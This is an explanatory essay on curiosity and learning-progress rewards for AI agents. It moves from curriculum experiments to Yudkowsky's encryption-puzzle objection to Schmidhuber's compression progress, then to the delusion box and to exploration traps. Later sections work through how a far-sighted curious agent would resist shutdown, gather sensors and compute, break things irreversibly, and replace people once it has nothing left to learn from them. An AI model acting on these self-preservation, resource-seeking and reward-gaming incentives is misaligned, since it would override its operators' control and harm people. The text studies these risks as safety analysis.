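A program must measure learning progress to follow it, but testing a learner on every goal in a long list takes too long. If the program updates its estimate for a goal only when the learner practises that goal, it misses improvements that carry over from similar goals. Researchers had often dealt with this by sorting goals into groups by hand.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model estimate its own progress. The model, which was small at 248 million weights, played a text game in which it could pick things up, grow plants, and use those to raise plant-eating and then meat-eating animals. About 80% of its 25,000 goals were impossible because something necessary, such as water, was missing, and only about 25 goals involved raising a meat-eater.

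A second copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. It learns from the results of recent attempts, and the program stores its earlier versions. The estimated progress on goal $g$ is

$$\text{progress}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|,$$

where $C_{\text{now}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$ are the predictions of the current and an earlier version. If the predicted chance has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, the progress is 0.4. Similar goals have similar representations inside the model, so practice on one also updates the estimates for the others. The program mostly picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, but always picks at least a fifth of them at random.

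Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, with updating only the practised goals, and with tracking progress in groups defined by experts, including one for all the impossible goals. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a 90% success rate in all four categories of possible goals without using expert groups. On goals the agent had never practised, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that updated only practised goals and 0.09 for the method that used expert groups.

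The expert groups still led to faster learning. When the program with expert groups explored at random, it first picked one of five groups, so it often chose the meat-eaters. MAGELLAN instead picked at random from the whole list, where only about one goal in 1,000 involved a meat-eater. If a fifth of its choices are random, such a goal comes up by chance about once in 5,000 attempts.

In one follow-up test, they stopped training when the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants but not the animals. Its progress on every goal was zero, so its curiosity had faded completely while there was still more to learn. They then replaced all the goals with new ones of the same kinds. MAGELLAN had no advantage here, and the methods with expert groups found the next source of progress sooner. In another run, the agent was already making progress with meat-eaters when the goals changed.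 MAGELLAN recognised the new meat-eater goals as similar, carried on with them, and did better than the other methods without expert groups. The estimate of progress kept the agent on a promising kind of goal, but the agent needed random choices to find the first one.

### Goals that unlock other goals

Some goals are worth practising mainly because they help with others. Suppose an agent has time for one more lesson before it loses its toys. It can improve by 1 on a toy that helps with nothing else, or by 0.5 on a lock that opens a box of new toys, which it can keep. If it considers only its progress on each task, it will choose the toy.

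*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that, even with perfect estimates, choosing the task with the most immediate progress is guaranteed to be best only if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change what the learner can learn later. Otherwise, the value of a lesson is the sum of the gain on the task itself, the gains on other tasks, and the future gains that the lesson makes possible. The argument that curiosity spreads depends on these future gains, which a simple measure of recent progress leaves out.

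They tried to put those gains back. Before training, a language model judged which tasks would help with which others. The program then scored each task $m$ by

$$\text{score}(m) = \text{progress}(m) \times \big(\text{importance}(m) + \alpha \times \text{help}(m)\big),$$

where $\text{help}(m)$ measures how much the task should help with unsolved tasks, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The program also gave some practice to tasks that the learner had never managed but now seemed ready for, since past progress says nothing about those.

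The test used 256 goals in Craftax, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and explore dungeons. When only one goal mattered, the full method succeeded 44% of the time at reaching the dungeon, 17% at collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% at placing a furnace. Plain learning progress succeeded 2%, 0% and 0% of the time, and practising only the target goal failed. The comparison favoured the full method, though, because the plain version counted only progress on the target, so it could not prioritise the steps towards it.

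A fairer comparison weighted all 256 goals equally. With a learner that could use only the game's basic moves, the new method was slightly ahead early on, but both methods ended up at about the same level. With a learner that could use skills it had already learned as ready-made steps, the new method averaged a 31.3% success rate, against 25.5%, and had some success on 41.3% of the goals, against 31.6%. Each figure is an average of five runs. Mastering a skill helps more with new goals when the learner can reuse that skill directly.

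### Who supplies the new domains

In all of these task-list experiments, the learner moved from tasks it had mastered to harder ones. Designers had either written the list or chosen the game and the model that extended it. Newer systems generate more of their tasks automatically.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) addresses a common problem in which agents in large game worlds improve quickly and then stall. Its system has a language model write new Craftax levels as code, suited to the agent's current ability. The system builds on levels where the agent succeeds at least half the time and whose earlier variations, if any, were all too hard. Agents trained this way scored 17% higher on average in the full game than those trained with the best rival method, and they won some late-game fights that agents trained with the other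 methods never won.

The system chooses among levels by scoring each one $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so the system becomes less likely to choose a level as the agent masters it. Unlike learning progress, this score would stay at its maximum forever for a level whose outcome depended on a coin toss.

The experiment also shows how competing rewards can block the spread. The game gives points for simple actions such as eating and gathering, and the agent collected those points instead of pursuing the goal of each new level. Mitsides and colleagues had to add a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected score in the full game. People also supplied the game engine, the first levels, the instructions to the language model and the full game that the new levels prepare for.

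*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that improves itself in new three-dimensional worlds. Separate models generate its tasks and evaluate its success, and another model generates the worlds. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions. It records its language model's stated belief in a hypothesis before and after testing it on real data, and searches for hypotheses where that belief changes a lot. It has no assigned research goal, but people supply the data.

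An agent that chooses its own tasks may not branch out much if nothing measures what it is learning. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, invent its own tasks on a computer. They gave it files for notes and told it to be curious. It solved its tasks well but kept choosing similar ones: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, and several programs to recognise perfect numbers and squares. These exercises are common in the text such models are trained on. Sometimes the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, and it set itself the same one again. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't write the advice down, so the change didn't last.

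## Puzzles an agent makes for itself

An agent that invents its own tasks can get stuck on trivial ones if nothing measures what it learns. If something does, the agent might instead invent tasks that score well but have no other use. Schmidhuber faced this objection on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists his talk as "Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity".

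The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was in the audience. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to create, Schmidhuber proposed gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it would lead the AI to build objects that generate random secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the keys. Yudkowsky told the story again in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which appeared as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. (Both accounts come from Yudkowsky's side. On his web page, Schmidhuber links to recordings of the talk but doesn't discuss the objection.)

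### A million 1s and a key

Suppose the device takes a million 1s and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key. An instruction to write a million 1s might take only 44 bits, but the encrypted stream looks random, so the agent has to store all million bits. Guessing the key is hopeless, because trying all $10^{77}$ or so possible keys at $10^{18}$ per second would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

Then the device shows the agent the key. If a decryption routine takes 5,000 bits, the agent can now replace the 1,000,256 bits it has received with 5,300: the routine, the key and the short instruction. The next puzzle, with a fresh key, needs only 300 more bits, because the agent already has the routine. (The device has to pick the keys itself, out of the agent's sight, since an agent that picked them would know them from the start.)

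An agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and this device lets it save more than 99.9% of them. Real observations can't match that, because they contain noise that no law can compress and patterns that the agent already knows. So Yudkowsky had good reason to call the device the maximum of Schmidhuber's proposed goal, at least if each new key earns a new reward.

The puzzle works only on an agent with limited computing power. The stream has a short description from the moment it arrives, so an ideal compressor would find that description without the key and gain nothing when the key appeared.

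### Whether the second key earns anything

The agent could earn reward whenever its stored history gets shorter, with no penalty when new data make it longer. Or it could earn reward only when a new compressor makes the same history, including the key, shorter than the old compressor did. The table assumes a compressor that can use a key wherever one appears in the history.

| Event | Stored length afterwards | Reward for any drop in length | Reward for a better compressor |
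|---|---|---|---|
| First stream arrives | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First key arrives, and the agent learns the routine | 5,300 | 994,700 | 994,956 |
| Second stream arrives | 1,005,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Second key arrives | 5,600 | 999,700 | 0 |
| Third stream arrives | 1,005,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Third key arrives | 5,900 | 999,700 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for any drop in length never needs to do anything but make and solve puzzles. After a thousand puzzles it has earned about a billion bits, much as an agent rewarded only for gains can collect reward by forgetting and relearning. Counting the increases as losses would stop this, because the agent would then lose 300 bits on each puzzle after the first. But that rule would also penalise the agent for seeing anything new, so the agent would do best in the dark room.

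An agent rewarded for improving its compressor gets no reward from the second key, even though the key makes the compressed history much shorter. The old compressor already contains the decryption routine, so it can decrypt the second stream as soon as the history includes the second key.

The published formulas support this second way of counting. Schmidhuber's 2008 formula compares both compressors on the same history. The newest version of the theory, in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), does the same by joining each new object to the agent's existing record and measuring how much further the combination can be compressed.

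Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows what such an agent would look for. Let $p_t$ be the compressor and $h_t$ the history at step $t$, let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$, and suppose the agent starts with nothing stored. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[C(p_t,h_{t+1})-C(p_{t+1},h_{t+1})\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[C(p_t,h_{t+1})-C(p_t,h_t)\big]-C(p_T,h_T).$$

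The sum on the right is the total number of bits used to store the observations as they arrived, and the last term is the length of the whole history at the end. The melody from earlier took 320 bits on arrival and 44 at the end, so its total reward is 276. Static takes as many bits at the end as it did on arrival, so it earns no reward. The agent should therefore look for data that take many bits to store at first but far fewer later.

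The first encrypted stream fits that description exactly. The second stream also adds a million bits to the compressed history when it arrives, but its key then shortens that history by 999,700 bits without any change to the compressor. This cancels almost all of the increase, and the agent gets no reward overall.

### When the key has to be learned

This result depends on what the compressor can do. Schmidhuber often uses the example of a neural network that predicts each observation from the ones before it. Such a network can't apply the key to the stream, because the stream came before the key. It has to store the key in its weights through training, and the new network then compresses the history better than the old one. Each fresh key would yield nearly a million bits of progress, even with both networks tested on the same history. (Ordinary training would probably not teach a network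 a strong cipher, but weaker scrambling might be enough.) Schmidhuber also allows compressors that reconstruct earlier data from later data, and these would not have the problem.

Testing both compressors on the same history stops the endless reward only if the compressor can treat a key as data. If it has to learn each key, the agent can still earn endless reward from puzzles it makes for itself.

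Even an agent that can look up keys could switch to a new cipher for each puzzle, and every new routine would earn it 994,956 bits, as the first one did. The compressor could close this loophole by learning to run any program that appears in the history and check whether its output matches an earlier part. After that, no puzzle that comes with its own solution would earn a reward, so the agent would have to make puzzles that it could solve only by discovering something. This would be closer to recreational mathematics than to cheating, though the discoveries might still be useless for anything else.

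Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital explains that when designers add a penalty to rule out one bad option, the next-best option is often a similar one that still isn't what they wanted. Here, testing on the same history rules out the fixed cipher, and the changing cipher takes its place.

### A test that the device passes

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a measure that predicts, before the agent makes any effort, where it will make progress. They distinguish new objects that are random from those that have patterns of their own and those that reveal new, shorter descriptions of what the agent already has. The last kind is the most interesting, and a 256-bit key that unlocks a million stored bits is an extreme case of it.

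They also prove that, under two common assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another breakthrough in the same data roughly halves with each additional bit of description length the agent searches without success. Ten more such bits would cut the chance to about a thousandth of what it was. They conclude that, all else being equal, the most promising object is the one that yielded progress most recently.

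By this rule, an encrypted stream that has resisted a long search looks hopeless, which is right as long as no key arrives. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's proofs concern fixed data, but an agent that applied the same rule to sources of data would favour those that had recently yielded progress, and a device that keeps issuing keys would always be among them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect mature agents to judge data by their content. Such an agent could learn that keys stop improving its compressor, provided that its reward reflected this.

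### Information gain about the laws of the world

Information gain seems to resist the trick better, because it rewards a change in beliefs instead of a saving in storage. Suppose the agent considers eight equally likely worlds. In four of them the device encrypts 1s, and in the other four it produces real noise. When the key decrypts the first stream, the agent rules out the four noise worlds and gains 1 bit. It gains nothing from the next puzzle, because it already expects a fresh random key in every remaining world.

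The designer has to decide what counts as knowledge, though. If each key counts as a fact about the world, each puzzle yields up to 256 bits. But then a million coin tosses would yield a million bits, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. Information gain avoids rewarding these puzzles only if the agent's beliefs are about the laws of its world and it treats keys as chance events, as the later version of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent treats random pictures.

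An ideal Bayesian agent resists the encryption device because it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but for the same reason it gains nothing from computing the digits of $\pi$ or proving a theorem. Compression progress rewards both because it counts patterns that a limited learner could have found but hadn't, which is also why the device works. Any reward for finding what an agent's data already imply will also reward puzzles the agent makes for itself, unless something distinguishes useful discoveries from useless ones.

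### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a related problem, in which an agent can place a box between itself and the world to change what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the box as a function $d$, so that when the world sends observation $o_e$, the agent receives $o = d(o_e)$. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking reward, a set goal or accurate predictions would all use the box. The prediction-seeking agent would use it because a box that always shows the same picture makes every prediction correct. They argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use it.

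A small example shows why. Suppose a sensor shows a number from 1 to 8 that identifies which of eight equally likely worlds the agent is in. Without the box, the agent gains 3 bits. A box that always shows 1 gives it nothing, and a box that shows only whether the number is odd or even gives it 1 bit. A box that swaps the numbers by a rule the agent knows gives it the full 3 bits, and no rule the agent knows can give it more. An unfamiliar box might be worth trying once to learn what it does, which fits the word "consistently".

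An agent driven by compression progress falls between these cases. A box that always shows the same picture would bore it, as the dark room does. Yudkowsky's device is the delusion box that suits this agent. It encrypts the agent's observations and reveals the key later, which adds nothing to what the agent can know about the world but lets the compressor make progress.

*Model-based Utility Functions* cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. It also points out that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised goals. Most designers want an agent that does more than acquire knowledge, and the resistance may not carry over once they add other goals.

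### Whether anything would limit the habit

One reply to Yudkowsky, that the computation required would make the device unattractive, fails under Schmidhuber's time-sensitive measure. If decrypting the stream took ten times as many steps as copying it out, the added penalty would be only $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, against a saving of nearly a million bits. The device also would not bore the agent by taking too long to compress, because the key makes the pattern quick to find. A penalty for computing would deter the agent only if it were much larger than the one in the formula.

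External reward is a more promising limit, but a weight on curiosity low enough to make the device unattractive makes most real discoveries unattractive too. Schmidhuber estimates the rate of human sensory input at 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a million-bit puzzle takes ten seconds, so an agent rewarded for any drop in length earns about 100,000 bits per second. If an outside job gives a reward of 1 per second, the agent prefers the job only if the weight on curiosity is below 0.00001. At that weight, the whole 276-bit reward from the melody is worth less than 0.003.

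The designer could cap the curiosity reward instead. This would make the device less rewarding relative to the job, but the agent could still earn the maximum curiosity reward every second from the device and only occasionally from science. Schmidhuber describes the drive as taking over when there is no external reward or no known way to get more. An agent with those priorities would do its job first and run the device the rest of the time.

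Schmidhuber justifies building in curiosity by assuming that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve other tasks. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". This assumption fails for the device, because each key explains one stream and is useless afterwards.

Another reply is that an agent with this weakness would never become capable enough to matter. If it found the trick early, it would spend its time on puzzles and learn little else. This is plausible for a software agent, which can generate a key and encrypt a stream with a few lines of code. But an agent that finds the trick late could become capable first. Suppose ordinary research earns 100 bits per step, the device would earn 100,000, and building it takes $n$ steps without reward. Building it is worthwhile if $\gamma^n > 0.001$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

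| Discount factor | Longest building time the agent will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 steps |
| 0.9 | 65 steps |
| 0.99 | 687 steps |

A short-sighted agent would keep doing research because the device takes too long to build. If its designers then made it more far-sighted or better at building, the same reward could lead it to abandon research for the device. Arbital calls this a "context disaster". The harmful option is out of reach during development, so the agent's good behaviour in that period is weak evidence of what it will do later. The reply therefore holds only for agents that discover the device before they have learned much.

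Schmidhuber's 1997 design, in which two modules bet against each other, has a better defence against such puzzles. A module that secretly held the key to an encrypted stream could win bets about it, but its gains would be the other module's losses, so the puzzles would add nothing to the total reward. The losing module would also lose less if it learned to refuse such bets.

A designer could also have a language model reject pointless tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did in Crafter. A model trained on human writing would probably reject a million encrypted 1s as uninteresting to people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that such filters work in practice but doubt that human taste is the right guide for a machine that learns differently from people, especially in fields that people haven't explored. A filter that lets the machine follow its own interests in those fields would have less human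 judgment to rely on when a new kind of puzzle appeared.

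## What a capable agent would want under such a drive

If an agent can't reward itself with encrypted 1s, because its compressor treats keys as ordinary data or a filter rejects pointless puzzles, it has to get its reward by learning about the world. In this section, an agent "wants" something if having it raises the total reward the agent expects. A far-sighted agent rewarded for progress would want several things besides knowledge.

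### Staying switched on

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber defines the agent's objective at time $t$ as

$$u(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $T$ is the end of the agent's life. He notes that this sum takes the agent's expected remaining lifespan into account, and with it the possibility of extending that lifespan. Nobody has to program in a wish to survive. An agent that no longer runs learns nothing, so it prefers to keep running whenever it expects more gains than losses. (With signed progress, an agent that expected only to forget would prefer to stop.) The reward also counts only the agent's own learning, so a promise that its successor would learn more gives it no reason to make way.

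How much the agent would give up to keep running depends on its world and on how far ahead it looks. Suppose its operators plan to switch it off after ten steps, and it could prevent this by making an effort now that it counts as a negative reward. In one world, new domains keep arriving and give a steady reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has only the toy, whose reward starts at 4 and halves each step.

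| Discount factor | Most effort worth making, endless new domains | Most effort worth making, one toy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.007 |

The reward itself gives any agent that plans past its shutdown a preference to keep running. That preference is strong only if the agent also has a long horizon and open access to new domains. But even the agent with one toy would prevent the shutdown if it knew the shutdown was coming and could stop it without losing any reward, because a tiny reward is enough to rank one plan above another.

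### Sensors, computing power and memory

An agent can't save more bits than it takes in, so a new sensor raises the limit on what it can earn. Ten times as much input could bring up to ten times the reward, provided the extra input contains new patterns. (Ten cameras pointed at the same wall wouldn't help.)

More computing power can make a boring domain interesting again, because irreducible error depends on the learner. Suppose the agent's error on recordings of foreign speech has levelled off at 6, so the domain no longer gives any reward. If a larger model could bring the error down to 1, the agent could earn a further reward of 5 there.

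Compression progress gives a larger reward for a pattern discovered late, as in the melody example. An agent that understood this would want a better compressor, but it might put off using one until it had collected more data.

Memory matters when the reward covers the agent's whole history. The agent with room for only three toys would gain 7 in reward from room for a fourth. If the reward compares errors only within each toy's own visits, extra memory is worth much less, because the agent loses no reward by forgetting.

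These are all means to more learning, and an agent has to look ahead to value them. Many other goals would give a far-sighted agent the same reasons to survive and gain resources, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Curiosity is unusual in that the agent's desire for these means can shrink. Once the agent has mastered everything it could reach even with better equipment, it has no reason to want the equipment.

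### Experiments that nobody can undo

A progress reward has no separate penalty for damage. It counts damage only as learning that the agent can no longer do.

Suppose the agent can break the toy open with a hammer, which gives a single reward of 5 and ends all other reward from the toy. Watching the intact toy gives 4, then 2, then 1, then nothing. An agent that considers only the next step breaks the toy at once, because 5 is more than 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting the three smaller rewards first brings the discounted total to about 10.3, so an agent that plans ahead watches until it has mastered the toy and then breaks it.

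Looking ahead delays the damage but prevents it only if the agent can still learn more from the intact object than from breaking it. Boredom limits how often the agent repeats the experiment. After breaking a few similar toys, it knows what they look like inside and gets no more reward from breaking another.

### Whether interest would protect people

Schmidhuber expects capable, curious AIs to be benign. He thinks they will be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, because both are full of patterns they don't yet understand. He has also said that the AIs will lose interest once they understand these patterns.

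This loss of interest could be good or bad for people. An agent that has mastered a subject has no reason to run more experiments on it, which most people would welcome if they were the subject. But the agent also has no reason to preserve what no longer teaches it anything. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it is still learning about the people in a town, and would get 0.01 per step from a telescope built on the same land. It leaves the town in place at first, but once its reward from the town falls to zero, the 0.01 is enough reason to replace the town with the telescope.

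The best reply on Schmidhuber's behalf is that people keep changing. An agent can keep learning about a changing target, so a civilisation that keeps inventing things might never bore it. But a capable agent could come to see new fashions and new wars as variations on patterns it already knows, and learn almost nothing from them. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the changes are good for the people who live through them.

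Elon Musk made a similar idea the safety plan of his AI company, xAI. In July 2023, he said he planned to make its models "maximally curious" (Fortune, 2023). He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming in a morality, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

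Musk defended the plan again in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Elon Musk*). He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so it would want to increase the amount of intelligence and how long it lasts. Schmidhuber's formula similarly implies that the agent would want to survive. Musk is reassured because he thinks the AI would also want to see where humanity goes. But he also said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the plan depends entirely on the AI's values.

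Patel asked why such an AI wouldn't prefer whatever else it could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots, all alike, and would lose the information about how humanity might develop. That argument is sound while the AI still has something to learn from humanity, because the small gain can't make up for the larger loss. Once the AI has nothing left to learn from people, any value in the extra robots would favor eliminating humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that an AI that valued variety could make its robots different from one another.

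Scott Alexander had already replied to the 2023 version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. Scientists have also built colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Or it might scan everyone, study simulations that use fewer resources instead, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

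The fruit-fly objection applies fully to an agent paid for learning progress. Some of the other published objections apply only to different kinds of curiosity:

- Alexander suggests that an AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise. Noise gives no learning progress, so this agent would find it boring.
- Alexander also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom and empties the solar system to make the job easy. An agent paid for progress would lose most of its future reward that way.
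- Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". That would tempt an agent that wants to have the answer, but an agent paid for progress earns nothing more once the answer is settled.

Musk has described a mission but has not published a reward formula, so it isn't clear which of these agents xAI would build. In the interview, he talked mostly about checking the AI's work against physical reality, which would reward correct answers whether or not the AI had learned anything new.

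Alexander's other main objection is that developers couldn't install the goal even if it were a good one. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would produce that behaviour. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. Its example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The page adds that an AI that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. A formula for progress reduces the problem of installing the goal, since a program can compute the reward exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will pursue the same thing in new situations.

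xAI's work now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Mowshowitz wrote in early 2026 that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk's answer was that safety is everyone's job there. In August, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Musk told staff that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported his view that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported the same day that the AI unit would get a new name, with no date set. Musk's public case has thus moved from an AI that keeps humanity around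 because it is interesting towards one in which the spread of intelligence itself counts as success.

### Why an agent that tries everything tries the traps

Curiosity can also be dangerous to the agent, a possibility that Schmidhuber's 2008 paper sets aside. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about this danger.

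Their theorem concerns agents that pursue external reward and come with a strong guarantee. The value of an agent's policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, scaled so that 1 is the best possible. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer program could describe, its value gets closer and closer to the best it could still achieve from its present position. (An agent at the bottom of a pit with no exit meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would be any better.)

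The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, for any event, either it happens or the agent eventually loses any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to cause its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom before it could no longer come to harm.

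The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has pulled a red lever ten times and nothing good has happened. Its experience fits the real world, but it fits equally well a world in which the eleventh pull brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never pulled the lever again would do badly in that other world, so an agent whose guarantee covers every world has to pull it. The same argument applies after every later pull. It also applies to long sequences of actions, as long as the situation in which they start keeps coming up.

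If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. That chance approaches zero as the number of pulls grows.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, which an asymptotically optimal agent has to settle.

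AIXI, which has no such guarantee, can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying that action at the start is worth about 0.59, more than the 0.5 from the first. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46. The agent stops trying, even though the rewards might begin at step 5,000. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

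An agent paid only for its own learning falls outside the theorem, and it doesn't have to keep trying the same lever, because the lever soon has nothing left to teach. But it has its own reason to approach a trap that it doesn't yet understand. Suppose it gives a closed door a 10% chance of hiding something that would destroy it. If it opens the door and survives, it gains about 0.15 bits, because it now knows that the door is safe. If it doesn't survive, it loses the $F$ bits it could still have learned elsewhere. Without discounting, opening the door is worthwhile if

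$$0.9 \times (0.15 + F) > F,$$

which means that $F$ must be less than about 1.4 bits. An agent with a whole world left to explore keeps the door shut, and one that has learned nearly everything else opens it. The prospect of new domains therefore makes the agent more careful of itself, as well as more determined to keep running. As its curiosity fades, it has less to lose.

### Letting a mentor do the exploring

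*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* showed that the guarantee in the theorem is achievable. Its agent, Inq (for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), mostly pursues external reward but sometimes sets off on an expedition, a plan of $m$ steps that it expects to teach it as much as possible. At each step, the chance that it follows a given expedition is

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

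where $\eta$ is a constant. The chance is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step expedition. Since Inq has to choose an expedition afresh at every step, it completes a given two-step expedition at most once in 144 attempts.

The formula contains no term for danger, so a trap that would teach Inq 2 bits attracts it as strongly as a harmless box that would teach it the same amount. Inq's chance of exploring goes to zero, but Cohen and colleagues show that it still tries everything, as do BayesExp and an agent that uses Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real.

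Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions, like the agent in the Limited Exploration Theorem, but it plans beyond a single episode. They prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

The experiments placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, cells that often gave a reward of 1, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson-sampling agent and its mentor, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps.

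The test favoured Mentee, because its mentor already knew the one fact that safety depended on. A human mentor in a new field of science may not know where the traps are. Cohen and colleagues also caution that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It could still do something fatal while pursuing reward, if it generalised badly from what it had learned.

A mentor also limits how far curiosity can spread, because the agent learns about what the mentor does and may never explore a domain that the mentor never enters. Alternatively, the agent could explore on its own while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer that method if the person can recognise danger as it arises, but they think people often avoid complicated, dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are unfamiliar, without knowing that they are dangerous. They compare mentoring to the way parents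 let children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Schmidhuber similarly notes that evolution favoured explorers but weeded out those who were too curious.

### Short horizons, small weights and closed worlds

A designer can remove most of these incentives by making the agent short-sighted, but a short-sighted agent will also stay with a toy it has mastered when opening the next door takes much effort. An agent designed to work towards distant discoveries will have a reason to care whether it is still running when it could make them.

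Most current systems avoid this conflict by separating the two roles. The Minecraft agent, for instance, was rewarded for fetching items, not for the learning progress that a program used to choose them. This separation is probably the strongest objection to applying the argument to existing systems, but the objection is weaker for agents that choose their own experiments, because they fill both roles.

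Giving curiosity a small weight shrinks only curiosity's share of the incentive to avoid shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.001 reduces the value of avoiding shutdown from 90 to 0.09. But if the same agent also earns an external reward of 0.3 per step, that reward alone makes avoiding shutdown worth about 27.

A closed environment works better, as the agent with one toy shows, but only if the agent can't get out. Once it has mastered everything inside, the outside world is the largest domain it hasn't explored. It has no record of progress there, but a capable agent could infer that there is something to learn, as the agent with the red boxes learned to expect a new pattern in each. An AI scientist would also need some access to the world to do its work.

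The evidence for all of this is thin. Researchers have tested progress rewards on small robots, video games and modest language models, but today's language-model agents receive no such reward. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to an agent that runs forever and doesn't predict when the accident will happen, and no practical system has the guarantee it assumes. A more direct test would give a far-sighted agent a progress reward and let it give up some of that reward to avoid being switched off, in one world where new domains keep appearing and another where they don't. If the argument is right, the agent should give up much more to keep running in the first world, and the amount it gives up in the second should shrink as it learns.
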